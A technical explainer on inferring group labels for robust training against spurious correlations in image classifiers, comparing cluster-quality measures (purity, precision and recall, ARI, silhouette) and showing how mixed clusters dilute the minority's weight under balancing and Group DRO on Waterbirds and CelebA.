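# How cluster purity limits the robustness gained from inferred group labels

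## Spurious correlations, groups and the two-stage method

Image classifiers often come to rely on spurious attributes, which are features that go with a class label in training but do not define the class. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training photographs that a model has to sort into land birds and water birds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto land backgrounds (forest) or water backgrounds (ocean or lake). They put 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background and the other 5% on the wrong one, which makes the background a spurious attribute.

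Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. On Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly and get the other 240 wrong. Those 240 images have little effect on the average. The rarest combination, water birds on land, has 56 images, so getting all of them right instead of none raises average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

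A large network can fit the exceptions too, at least in training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a small synthetic problem to show how this can happen. Each input has one feature that defines the class, one spurious feature on a larger scale, which makes it faster to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the spurious feature to separate most of the data and the noise to memorize the exceptions one by one, but memorized noise does not help it classify new examples. Preventing memorization does not solve the problem. When Sagawa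 and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights, the model could no longer fit everything, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on test images.

A true group consists of all examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Within a class, the large group that follows the spurious correlation is the majority group and the small one that breaks it is the minority group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all true groups:

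$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr\left[\hat{y}_\theta(x)=y \mid g\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of true groups and $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ is the class that a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts for input $x$.

The second common test case is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, because few of the blond people are men. The table describes both datasets. The Waterbirds counts come from Kumar (2026), *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, and the CelebA counts come from Idrissi and colleagues.

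| Dataset | True group | Training images | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird on land | 3,498 | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | Land bird on water | 184 | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | Water bird on water | 1,057 | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | Water bird on land | 56 | 5.0% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 94.3% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 5.7% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 51.7% |
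| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 48.3% |

In CelebA, unlike in Waterbirds, only the blond class has a small minority group, because the non-blond class splits almost evenly between men and women. Being male is a reliable shortcut to the non-blond label, since 98% of the men are not blond, but being female does not predict blond hair, because most of the women are not blond either. An ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

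### Training on known groups

If every training example carries a group label $g_i$, training can aim at the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the highest of the groups' average losses:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\frac{\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)}{n_g}$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Because each group's loss is averaged over that group alone, 56 water birds on land can determine the objective as easily as 3,498 land birds on land. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to them.

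Group DRO can lose its advantage over ERM when a network fits every training example perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero and the maximum loss barely differs from the average. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. With a strong weight penalty, it scored 86.7%, against 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Correct group labels therefore do not guarantee a robust model, and a poor result is not necessarily due to wrong labels.

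Group balancing is a simpler method that makes every listed group count equally, either by discarding examples from larger groups until all groups match the smallest in size (subsampling) or by drawing from each group with equal probability (reweighting). Subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, yet it works about as well as any other method. Over four benchmarks, Idrissi and colleagues measured an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8% for subsampling, 78.4% for reweighting, 80.5% for Group DRO and 73.5% for ERM. The two forms of balancing behave differently in very large networks. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making the network larger increased worst-group error under reweighting but reduced it under subsampling.

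### Inferring the groups

Both techniques require someone to know which attribute misleads the model and to have recorded it for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that, for a model that detects toxic comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity a comment mentions. The two-stage method doesn't need these labels. Its first stage assigns each training example to an inferred group, and its second stage runs Group DRO or group balancing on the inferred groups as if they were the true ones.

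*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduces George, a method that infers group labels by clustering. George first trains a network with ERM on the class labels alone. It then runs the training images through this network and keeps the activations of the second-to-last layer as features. These are the numbers from which the last layer computes its prediction.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that the features of a network trained only on bird types will carry information about backgrounds if the network is less accurate on some backgrounds than on others. If two groups within a class had the same distribution in feature space, the network would be equally accurate on both, because its predictions depend only on the features. When one group has a higher error rate, a larger share of it must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two groups must be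 separable to some degree. The larger the accuracy gap, the more separable they are. The argument establishes only some separation, which is a much weaker result than clean clusters.

George next reduces the features to a few dimensions. It can do this with UMAP, which compresses data while trying to keep neighbouring points together. Alternatively, it can keep only the component of the features perpendicular to the decision boundary, a single number that measures how far an image falls on the right or wrong side. The standard version of George uses only this number on Waterbirds and CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues concede that this essentially amounts to picking out the images that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong, and they call it crude but effective.

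The clustering is done separately within each class, because the class labels are known and only the spurious attribute has to be guessed. George fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions with two to ten clusters and keeps the number with the best Silhouette score, which is high when the members of a cluster lie close to one another and far from other clusters. Sohoni and colleagues had found that common clustering methods often missed small clusters, and the group of interest is small by definition. For features of more than one dimension, George therefore also splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that is large enough and has a better Silhouette score than the same points had before.

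In the second stage, George trains a new model with Group DRO, using the cluster assignments in place of $g_i$ in the formula above. It also decides when to stop training from the lowest accuracy on any cluster in the validation data, so it never uses true group labels. On the worst group of both datasets, George did better than ERM but worse than Group DRO with true labels, and the gap to Group DRO was wide on CelebA.

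Other methods infer groups without clustering. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. A model stopped early should have learned little beyond the shortcut, so its mistakes should fall mostly on examples where the shortcut fails.

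*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) also starts from a trained reference model. Its method, EIIL, searches for the split of the training data that most violates invariance, the condition that the same features should predict the same labels in every part. If the reference model relies on the background, this split puts images whose background matches their label in one part and the exceptions in the other. A robust trainer such as Group DRO can then use the parts as its groups.

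The methods differ in how much they rely on group labels. According to the overview in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), JTT and EIIL still use group labels in the validation data to choose settings, while George uses none.

### The gap to true labels

True group labels, called oracle labels when used as a reference point, usually give higher worst-group accuracy than inferred ones. Three comparisons on Waterbirds show this pattern. In the third, Kumar blurs each training image and puts it in the inferred minority of its class if blurring changes the trained model's prediction.

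| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ERM | Inferred groups | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues, EIIL | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, JTT | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Kumar, blurring | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

In each row, the inferred groups close at least three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle, leaving about five points. The scores themselves are not comparable between rows, since ERM alone varies by 15 points. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% with ERM on the same dataset after a long search over settings, guided by group labels on the validation data, which is about what Kumar's model reached with oracle labels.

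In some rows, the last five points may reflect more than wrong labels. JTT repeats a fixed set of examples a fixed number of times, while its oracle is Group DRO, so the training method differs as well as the labels. EIIL supplies two groups, while its oracle has four. Kumar's comparison is the cleanest because the two models differ only in the sampling weights that follow from the labels, but it covers one dataset and one random seed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied the same design more widely, running each correction method that needs group labels once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions behind a model's predictions. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small minority groups.

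Inferred groups sometimes give better results than true ones. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks SPARE, a method that clusters a model's outputs early in training. SPARE reached 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.1% for group balancing with true group labels and 85.7% for Group DRO, but group balancing beat SPARE on most of the other datasets. Creager and colleagues report a smaller advantage for inferred groups on a task with coloured digits, where training on EIIL's split gave 68.4% test accuracy and training on the split supplied with the dataset gave 65.5%. However, the supplied split separated two batches of data rather than the true groups. Colour predicted the label to slightly different degrees in the two batches, and EIIL could look for a sharper contrast.

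A bound on worst-group accuracy, given the accuracy of the group labels, would help show how much of the usual gap comes from wrong labels. Such a bound could be a guarantee that worst-group accuracy will be at least a certain level when the labels are accurate enough, or a ceiling that it cannot exceed when they are too inaccurate. Liu and colleagues mean a ceiling when they call Group DRO with true labels an oracle that "upper bounds" what one might expect from methods without them, but the SPARE result shows that even this ceiling is a rule of thumb. A single model can refute either kind of claim, a guarantee by doing badly on accurate groups or a ceiling by doing well on inaccurate ones.

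## How to measure the match between clusters and true groups

Both kinds of bound require a measure of how accurate the inferred groups are. Researchers use several measures, and because the minority is small, a clustering can score well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose a class has 1,000 training images, 950 from the majority group and 50 from the minority group, the same proportions as in each class of Waterbirds. The simplest clustering puts the whole class in one cluster. A more useful one, called the broad split here, puts 47 minority and 94 majority images in one cluster and the other 3 minority and 856 majority images in a second. The first cluster contains almost all the minority images, and they make up a third of it, compared with one in twenty in the whole class.

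The broad split is realistic. Sohoni and colleagues found that, in every run on Waterbirds, George produced a cluster of roughly this composition for the land birds on water.

### Purity and inverse purity

Purity is the share of examples that belong to the most common true group of their own cluster. Inverse purity reverses the roles: it takes the cluster that holds most of each true group and counts the examples inside it, so it falls when a group is scattered over many clusters. For $N$ examples with clusters $C_j$ and true groups $G_k$, the formulas are

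$$\mathrm{Purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |C_j\cap G_k|,\qquad \mathrm{Inverse\ purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_j\cap G_k|$$

The single cluster has a purity of 950/1,000, or 95%. The broad split has the same purity because majority images outnumber minority images in both of its clusters (94 to 47, and 856 to 3). Purity changes only when minority images outnumber majority images in some cluster. Until then, every minority image counts as an error, whichever cluster it is in. Even a perfect separation would raise purity by only five points.

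Inverse purity ranks the two clusterings in the wrong order, with 100% for the single cluster and 90.3% for the broad split. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses purity and inverse purity to check whether software crashes have been sorted by the bug that caused them. It points out that a single cluster always has perfect inverse purity and that one cluster per item always has perfect purity, so it reads the two together and also reports an F-measure. For one group and one cluster, the F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the group's share of the cluster) and recall (the cluster's share of the group). The overall score is the average of each group's best value, weighted by group size.

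Combining the measures does not help much when one group is rare. The F-measure is 93.0% for the single cluster and 92.4% for the broad split, because the majority group has 95% of the weight. Similarly, in the crash data for one program with eight known bugs, a single cluster scored 74% and a grouping into 22 clusters scored 68%. Yet Herter and colleagues considered the 22 clusters acceptable for further analysis and the single cluster uninformative.

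Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. Splitting a cluster can never lower it, because the most common group in each piece has at least as many images there as the old cluster's most common group. How much purity rises by chance depends on the sizes of the groups and clusters. Randomly splitting a large, evenly balanced class into pairs raises expected purity from 50% to 75%. Doing the same to the 1,000-image class adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. With a hundred images per cluster, the chance gain is about four points in the balanced class and almost zero in the 1,000-image class.

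A reported purity is hard to interpret without the number of clusters and the purity of one cluster per class on the same images. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives enough information to work out both. Its method clusters images within each class and uses the clusters to guide an image generator. Purity is measured against the spurious attribute, which within a class is the same as measuring it against the true groups. For Waterbirds, the paper reports a purity of 93.7% with 180 clusters, while one cluster per class would score 86.0% on the same images. This analysis reclustered the training and validation images together, and the combined set is more balanced than the training set alone, where one cluster per class would score 95.0%.

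On CelebA, the 1,089 clusters have a purity of 98.2%, against a baseline of 58.0%. They clearly follow gender, but this purity doesn't establish that they separate blond men from blond women. About 3,300 of the 182,637 images lie outside the most common group of their cluster, and only 1,569 images show blond men, so all of the blond men could be in clusters made up mostly of blond women.

### Minority precision and minority recall

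Two further measures look at the rare group directly. For a cluster $C$ and the minority group $M$,

$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{|C\cap M|}{|C|},\qquad \mathrm{Recall}=\frac{|C\cap M|}{|M|}$$

In the broad split, the cluster with 47 minority images has a minority precision of 47/141, or 33%, and a minority recall of 47/50, or 94%. A cluster drawn at random would have an expected precision of 5%, the minority's share of the class, so 33% is a large improvement even though two thirds of the cluster's images are not from the minority. Both measures are needed, because the single cluster has perfect recall and a cluster containing only one minority image would have perfect precision.

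Sohoni and colleagues report both precision and recall for the cluster that best matches each poorly performing group. Each figure is a threshold that the cluster exceeded in a stated share of runs, not an average. Recall can look too low when a method splits a group into several clusters. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the best cluster for benign images without a coloured patch had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.59. Most of the missing images were in other clusters of the same kind, and merging these clusters raised recall above 0.97.

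Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, also evaluate inferred groups by precision and recall. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, then combines the prediction with the class label to infer each example's group. Each true group corresponds to one inferred group, so they don't need to search for the best-matching cluster.

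### Group inference accuracy

Group inference can also be scored as an ordinary classification task. Each image gets a predicted status $\hat m_i$, majority or minority, usually by treating the smaller cluster of a class as its minority, and the score is the share of predictions that match the true status $m_i$:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat m_i=m_i]$$

This works for classes with more than two groups if the smaller groups are pooled. Joshi and colleagues do this by counting every example outside a class's majority group as minority. Their SpuCoSun dataset has four groups per class, so accuracy after pooling does not measure confusion among the three smaller groups.

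In the 1,000-image class, putting every image in a single cluster labeled as the majority gives an accuracy of 95%, while the broad split gets 90.3%. Averaging the accuracy of the two groups removes the advantage of ignoring the minority, so the single cluster scores 50% and the broad split 92%. In a balanced class, plain accuracy is informative enough. Sohoni and colleagues report that one version of George separates men from women among the non-blond CelebA images with about 95% accuracy. Labeling every image in that class as a woman would give 52%, because that is the share of women in it.

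### Adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two partitions by looking at pairs of examples. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, use it as their main measure of group quality. With slightly condensed notation, their formula is

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\frac{1}{2}(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

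$$S=\sum_{j,k}\binom{|C_j\cap G_k|}{2},\qquad A=\sum_k\binom{|G_k|}{2},\qquad B=\sum_j\binom{|C_j|}{2}$$

$A$ counts the pairs that share a true group, $B$ the pairs that share a cluster, and $S$ the pairs that share both. $E$ is the expected value of $S$ if the images were shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. An ARI of 1 means the partitions are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

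For the single cluster, $S$ and $E$ are both 452,000, so the ARI is 0. For the broad split, $S$ is 371,395, $A$ is 452,000, $B$ is 378,381 and $E$ is about 342,399, which gives

$$\mathrm{ARI}\approx\frac{371{,}395-342{,}399}{415{,}191-342{,}399}\approx 0.40$$

The two clusterings therefore have different ARIs even though their purity is the same. ARI is also less prone to inflation when the number of clusters grows, since 1,000 clusters of one image each have an ARI of 0.

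However, ARI does not show which kind of error a clustering makes. For example, a narrow split puts 14 minority images and 1 majority image in one cluster and everything else in the other. Its ARI is also 0.40, but its small cluster is 93% minority and contains only 28% of the minority group. The table compares this split with the other clusterings and with a pose split, which divides the class into left-facing and right-facing birds, with 25 minority images in each half.

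| Clustering | Minority/majority images in each cluster | Purity | Inverse purity | Group inference accuracy | Minority precision | Minority recall | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cluster | 50/950 | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Pose split | 25/475, 25/475 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Broad split | 47/94, 3/856 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 33.3% | 94.0% | 0.40 |
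| Narrow split | 14/1, 36/949 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 28.0% | 0.40 |

The table gives precision and recall for the cluster with the larger minority share, or for either half of the pose split. Accuracy for the single cluster is computed by counting all its images as majority.

The broad and narrow splits have the same ARI but make different mistakes. The broad split separates 80,605 pairs that belong together, nearly all of them pairs of majority images, and wrongly joins 6,986. The narrow split separates only 1,453 pairs but wrongly joins 34,178, mostly a minority image with a majority image. The narrow split makes fewer mistakes in total, but a random split into its cluster sizes, 15 and 985 images, would also make fewer than a random split into the broad split's 141 and 859. ARI corrects for this difference, which makes the two scores equal. The better split for training depends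 on how much weight the minority receives once the clusters are balanced, which ARI does not measure.

ARI also depends on whether it is calculated within each class or over the whole dataset. On the Waterbirds training set, leaving each class as one cluster gives an ARI of 0 within either class but 0.87 over all four groups, because the known class labels account for most of the agreement. Zeng and colleagues define the score over the whole dataset but also plot it for single classes, so readers may need to check which version a figure uses.

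### Scores with and without group labels

All of these measures require true group labels for at least some images, which the two-stage method is meant to do without. Luo and colleagues use these labels only to evaluate the clusters afterwards. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small labelled validation set to choose between clusterings. Joshi and colleagues estimate that scoring the inferred groups directly in this way reduces the computation needed to choose settings for group inference methods by a factor of about 100.

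A small set gives only a rough estimate of recall. A random sample of 100 images from the example class would contain about five minority images, so each one found or missed would change measured recall by 20 percentage points. Precision is easier to estimate because someone can inspect a sample from the cluster. Finding the 3 minority images among the other 859 takes much more work.

The human labels may also be a questionable standard. Han and Zou examined images that GIC had misgrouped and found that it tended to group images with similar content that the labels separated. An agreement score counts all of these groupings as errors, whether or not they harm training.

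Internal scores need no group labels because they use only the positions of the examples in feature space. The most common is the silhouette score that George relies on, which for example $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the mean distance from the example to the other members of its own cluster, and $b_i$ is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a clustering's score is the average over its examples. The score measures how well the clusters are separated, but the feature that best separates the images may not be the spurious attribute. If left-facing and right-facing birds formed two tight clusters in feature space, splitting by pose would give a high silhouette score and an ARI of 0.

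A good silhouette score also doesn't establish that the data contains distinct groups. Herter and colleagues used the score to choose the number of clusters for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and got 20 clusters for one program whose crashes all came from a single bug.

The silhouette score can also favour the wrong features. Sohoni and colleagues replaced George's features with BiT embeddings, which come from a network pretrained on a very large image collection. On CelebA, the precision threshold for the blond-men cluster rose from 0.14 to 0.93, while the recall threshold fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Yet the BiT clusters had a much lower silhouette score, so George's automatic selection would not have chosen them. Always using BiT would not have solved the problem, because its clusters were worse than the standard ones on the other datasets.

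Using silhouette to choose settings within one method seems less risky. Zeng and colleagues did this for GRASP, which clusters examples by the gradient of their loss (the direction in which each example would push the model's parameters). On Waterbirds, GRASP reached an ARI of 0.75 with settings chosen by silhouette and 0.81 with settings chosen using true group labels on the validation data. For George, the scores were 0.28 and 0.32.

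## How mixed clusters weaken robust training

Group balancing and Group DRO both steer training by giving each inferred group a weight. When a cluster contains images from two true groups, its weight applies to both. If $p$ is the minority precision of cluster $C$, the cluster's average loss is

$$L_C(\theta)=p\,L_{C\cap M}(\theta)+(1-p)\,L_{C\cap A}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{C\cap M}$ and $L_{C\cap A}$ are the average losses of the minority and majority images in the cluster, respectively. Raising the weight on $L_C$ raises the weight on both terms in the same proportion. In the broad split, one cluster has 47 minority and 94 majority images, so two thirds of any weight added to it goes to majority images. A model can lower its loss on those images by using the shortcut that the extra weight is meant to discourage.

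### The effective minority share

The effective minority share is the minority's share of total training weight within its class after balancing. For two clusters it follows from precision and recall. Suppose the minority makes up a fraction $m$ of the class, and one cluster has minority precision $p$ and minority recall $r$. The minority images in that cluster are a fraction $mr$ of the class. They are also a fraction $p$ of the cluster, so the cluster contains $mr/p$ of the class. The other cluster contains the remaining $1-mr/p$, including $m(1-r)$ from the minority. If each cluster receives half the weight, the effective minority share $s$ is the average of the two clusters' minority precisions:

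$$s=\frac{p}{2}+\frac{m(1-r)}{2\left(1-\frac{mr}{p}\right)}$$

With perfect clusters, $p$ and $r$ are both 1 and $s$ is one half. When $p=m$, the cluster has the same composition as the class and the formula gives $s=m$, so balancing gains nothing. This happens with the pose split and, on average, with random clusters. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect when clusters are used to help a language model adapt to people with different preferences. On a set of film ratings, accuracy was 75.7% with the original clusters and 71.9% for the baseline without them. The gain shrank as random cluster labels replaced the original ones and vanished when all the labels were random.

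The size of the clusters matters too. If $a=mr/p$ is the share of the class in the minority-rich cluster and $q$ is the minority precision of the other cluster, the formula can be rewritten as

$$s=m+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\right)(p-q)$$

Balancing the two clusters helps only if the minority-rich cluster contains less than half of the class. Suppose a class of 1,000 images has 45 minority and 655 majority images in one cluster, and 5 minority and 295 majority images in the other. Balancing then lowers the minority's share from 5% to 4.0%, because it takes weight away from the larger cluster, where most of the minority images are.

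The broad and narrow splits have the same ARI but very different effective minority shares. The share is 16.8% for the broad split. The narrow split, which puts 14 minority images and 1 majority image in a separate cluster, has a share of 48.5%. If both classes of Waterbirds had the broad split, a rule that used only the background would be right on 83% of the weighted data, down from 95% without balancing. With the narrow split, it would be right on about 52%, close to chance.

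The narrow split may not be better for training. About 96% of the minority's weight falls on those 14 images, and the other 36 minority images share the rest. A large network could memorize 14 images and learn little that applies to new ones. Even a cluster consisting of a single minority image would give an effective minority share of 52%. The share depends mostly on precision, so it is informative only when recall is high enough for the cluster to contain a reasonable number of distinct minority images.

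### George's clusters and their results

Sohoni and colleagues give enough detail to apply the formula to real clusters. The table lists the precision and recall thresholds for the best-matching cluster of each poorly performing group, and the share of runs that exceeded both. The last column, which is not from their paper, comes from putting the thresholds into the formula for $s$.

| Dataset and features | Group | Share of class | Precision above | Recall above | Runs | Effective minority share |
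|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% | 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% | 16.7% |
| CelebA, standard features | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% | 7.6% |
| CelebA, BiT features | Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% | 47.5% |
| U-MNIST | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% | 27.2% |
| ISIC | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% | 39.8% |

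U-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from which Sohoni and colleagues removed 95% of the 8s. The model has to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for every dataset except ISIC, for which they used a different score.

| Dataset and features | ERM | George | Group DRO with oracle labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 47% |
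| CelebA, standard features | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 27% |
| CelebA, BiT features | 40.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 96% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 62% |

CelebA provides the clearest comparison because the second stage used the same settings for both sets of clusters. At the thresholds, the standard cluster for blond men contains about 38% of the blond class, and roughly six in seven of its images show women. Balancing would raise the men's share only from 6% to 7.6%. The BiT cluster misses more of the men but contains few women, so balancing would raise their share to almost half. George's worst-group accuracy with BiT clusters was within two points of the oracle, even though recall may have been as low as 0.68. That recall would still capture more than 900 images of blond men, compared with the 14 images in the narrow split.

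The BiT clusters also separated men from women accurately in the non-blond class, while the standard clusters separated them poorly in both classes. Some of the improvement from 53.7% to 87.3% may come from the non-blond class, which the calculation for blond men leaves out. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.5%.

Even the smaller improvement, from 40.3% to 53.7%, probably has little to do with the clusters. Sohoni and colleagues report that George with standard features did poorly on CelebA even compared with Group DRO using uninformative groups, either the class labels alone or random subgroups. One likely source of the improvement is class balancing. Blond people make up only 15% of the training images, so giving the two classes equal weight would raise blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the total training weight without any information about gender. The effective minority share leaves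 out this gain because it measures weight within a class. The Group DRO runs also used a much stronger penalty on model weights than ERM did, which may also have contributed.

Across the four rows, the fraction of the gap closed rises with the effective minority share. This is weak evidence for a general relationship, since the rows come from three different tasks and CelebA supplies both the lowest and the highest value. The relationship is also not proportional. On Waterbirds, George closed nearly half the gap even though the minority groups' effective shares were only about 10% and 17%.

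Results on ISIC show that good clusters do not always help. They are reported as AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. For benign lesions that needed a biopsy, the AUROC was 0.875 with ERM and 0.876 with George. For benign images without a coloured patch, it was 0.922 with ERM, 0.912 with George and 0.923 with Group DRO on the true patch labels. Since even the true labels brought almost no improvement on the images without a patch, the quality of inferred labels can hardly matter there. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder to classify, because Group DRO did not reduce even the training loss on them by much.

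The calculated shares illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions. Actual precision and recall were higher than the thresholds by unknown amounts, and higher precision would generally raise the share. The formula also assumes two clusters per class, while George could use more. With $k$ equally weighted clusters, the share is the average of $k$ precisions, so a perfect minority cluster among five would receive only 20% of the weight. George also does not weight its clusters equally, because its second stage is Group DRO.

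### Group DRO on mixed clusters

If $w_j$ is the weight of cluster $j$ within a class and $p_j$ is its minority precision, the minority's share of the weight is $\sum_j w_j p_j$. Balancing fixes the $w_j$ in advance, while Group DRO changes them during training in response to each cluster's loss, so it can put more than half the weight on a minority-rich cluster. With the broad split, the minority's share is 17% under balancing and would rise to 33% if the minority-rich cluster received all of the class's weight. This is the maximum, because no weighting can give the minority a larger share than it has in the cluster where it is most common.

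The minority can therefore get more than half of the weight only if it outnumbers the majority in some cluster. Purity rises above its one-cluster baseline exactly when this happens. Smaller improvements in the clustering leave purity unchanged but can still increase the minority's weight.

Group DRO also prioritizes clusters by their average loss, so low losses on the majority images can mask a high loss on the minority. Suppose the minority images in the broad split's smaller cluster have an average loss of 0.9 and the majority images 0.06. The minority makes up about a third of the cluster, so the cluster's average loss is 0.34, and Group DRO would prioritize any other cluster with a loss of 0.35. If the minority made up only 14% of the cluster, the average would be 0.18. Training can also lower the average by improving on the majority images while the minority's loss stays high. Theorems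 about inaccurate groups address how large the minority's loss can be in the worst case.

When the group labels are correct, adjusting group weights in response to the loss often helps. Sagawa and colleagues used true groups to compare Group DRO with balancing over the same range of penalties, and also tried a group-size adjustment for Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% for Group DRO and 88.0% for balancing. On CelebA, it was 88.9% and 83.3%. The difference was largest on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious attribute, because they are common in contradictions. Group DRO reached 77.7%, while balancing reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. Balancing appeared to overemphasize the rare group at the expense of the others.

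Sagawa and colleagues also proved that, for convex losses and under some technical conditions, there is a fixed set of weights that makes the Group DRO solution a minimizer of the weighted average loss. This result can fail for neural networks, because their losses are non-convex. In their counterexample with two data points, Group DRO finds a model with a worst loss of 0.6, while the model that minimizes the weighted average has a worst loss of 1.0, whatever the weights. The minority's share of the weight therefore doesn't fully describe what Group DRO does to a network.

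Mixed clusters also weaken the group-size adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. This gives more weight to small groups, which are easier to overfit. With true groups, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. George used the same adjustment, with $C=3$ on CelebA, but had to calculate it from cluster sizes. A true group of 1,387 blond men would have 0.081 added to its loss. The standard cluster would get only 0.032, because majority images bring its size to about 8,700 at the thresholds in the table.

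Dividing the data more finely can make up for some of these problems. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, then added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO on the resulting 64 groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the true groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good stand-in for gender, so some of the 64 groups probably consisted mostly of blond men, and group DRO could raise their weights without raising the weight of every blond woman.

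### Reweighting inside clusters

Another response is to accept mixed clusters and weight the examples inside them differently. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) propose one such method, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. They call a partition imperfect if its groups are mixed and no weighting of the groups removes the spurious correlation.

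Their example has a spurious attribute $S$ and a label $Y$, each either 0 or 1, and two equally large groups. In one group, every example with $S=1$ has $Y=1$, while examples with $S=0$ are evenly divided between the labels. In the other, every example with $S=0$ has $Y=0$, while examples with $S=1$ are evenly divided. The attribute matches the label in 75% of each group, and therefore in 75% of any weighted mixture of them. Group DRO can weaken the link between $S=1$ and $Y=1$ only by strengthening the link between $S=0$ and $Y=0$.

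GC-DRO keeps the group weights $q(g)$ and adds a weight $q(x,y\mid g)$ for each example within its group. It minimizes the highest expected loss over all weights that satisfy

$$q(g)\le\frac{p_{\mathrm{train}}(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g}$$

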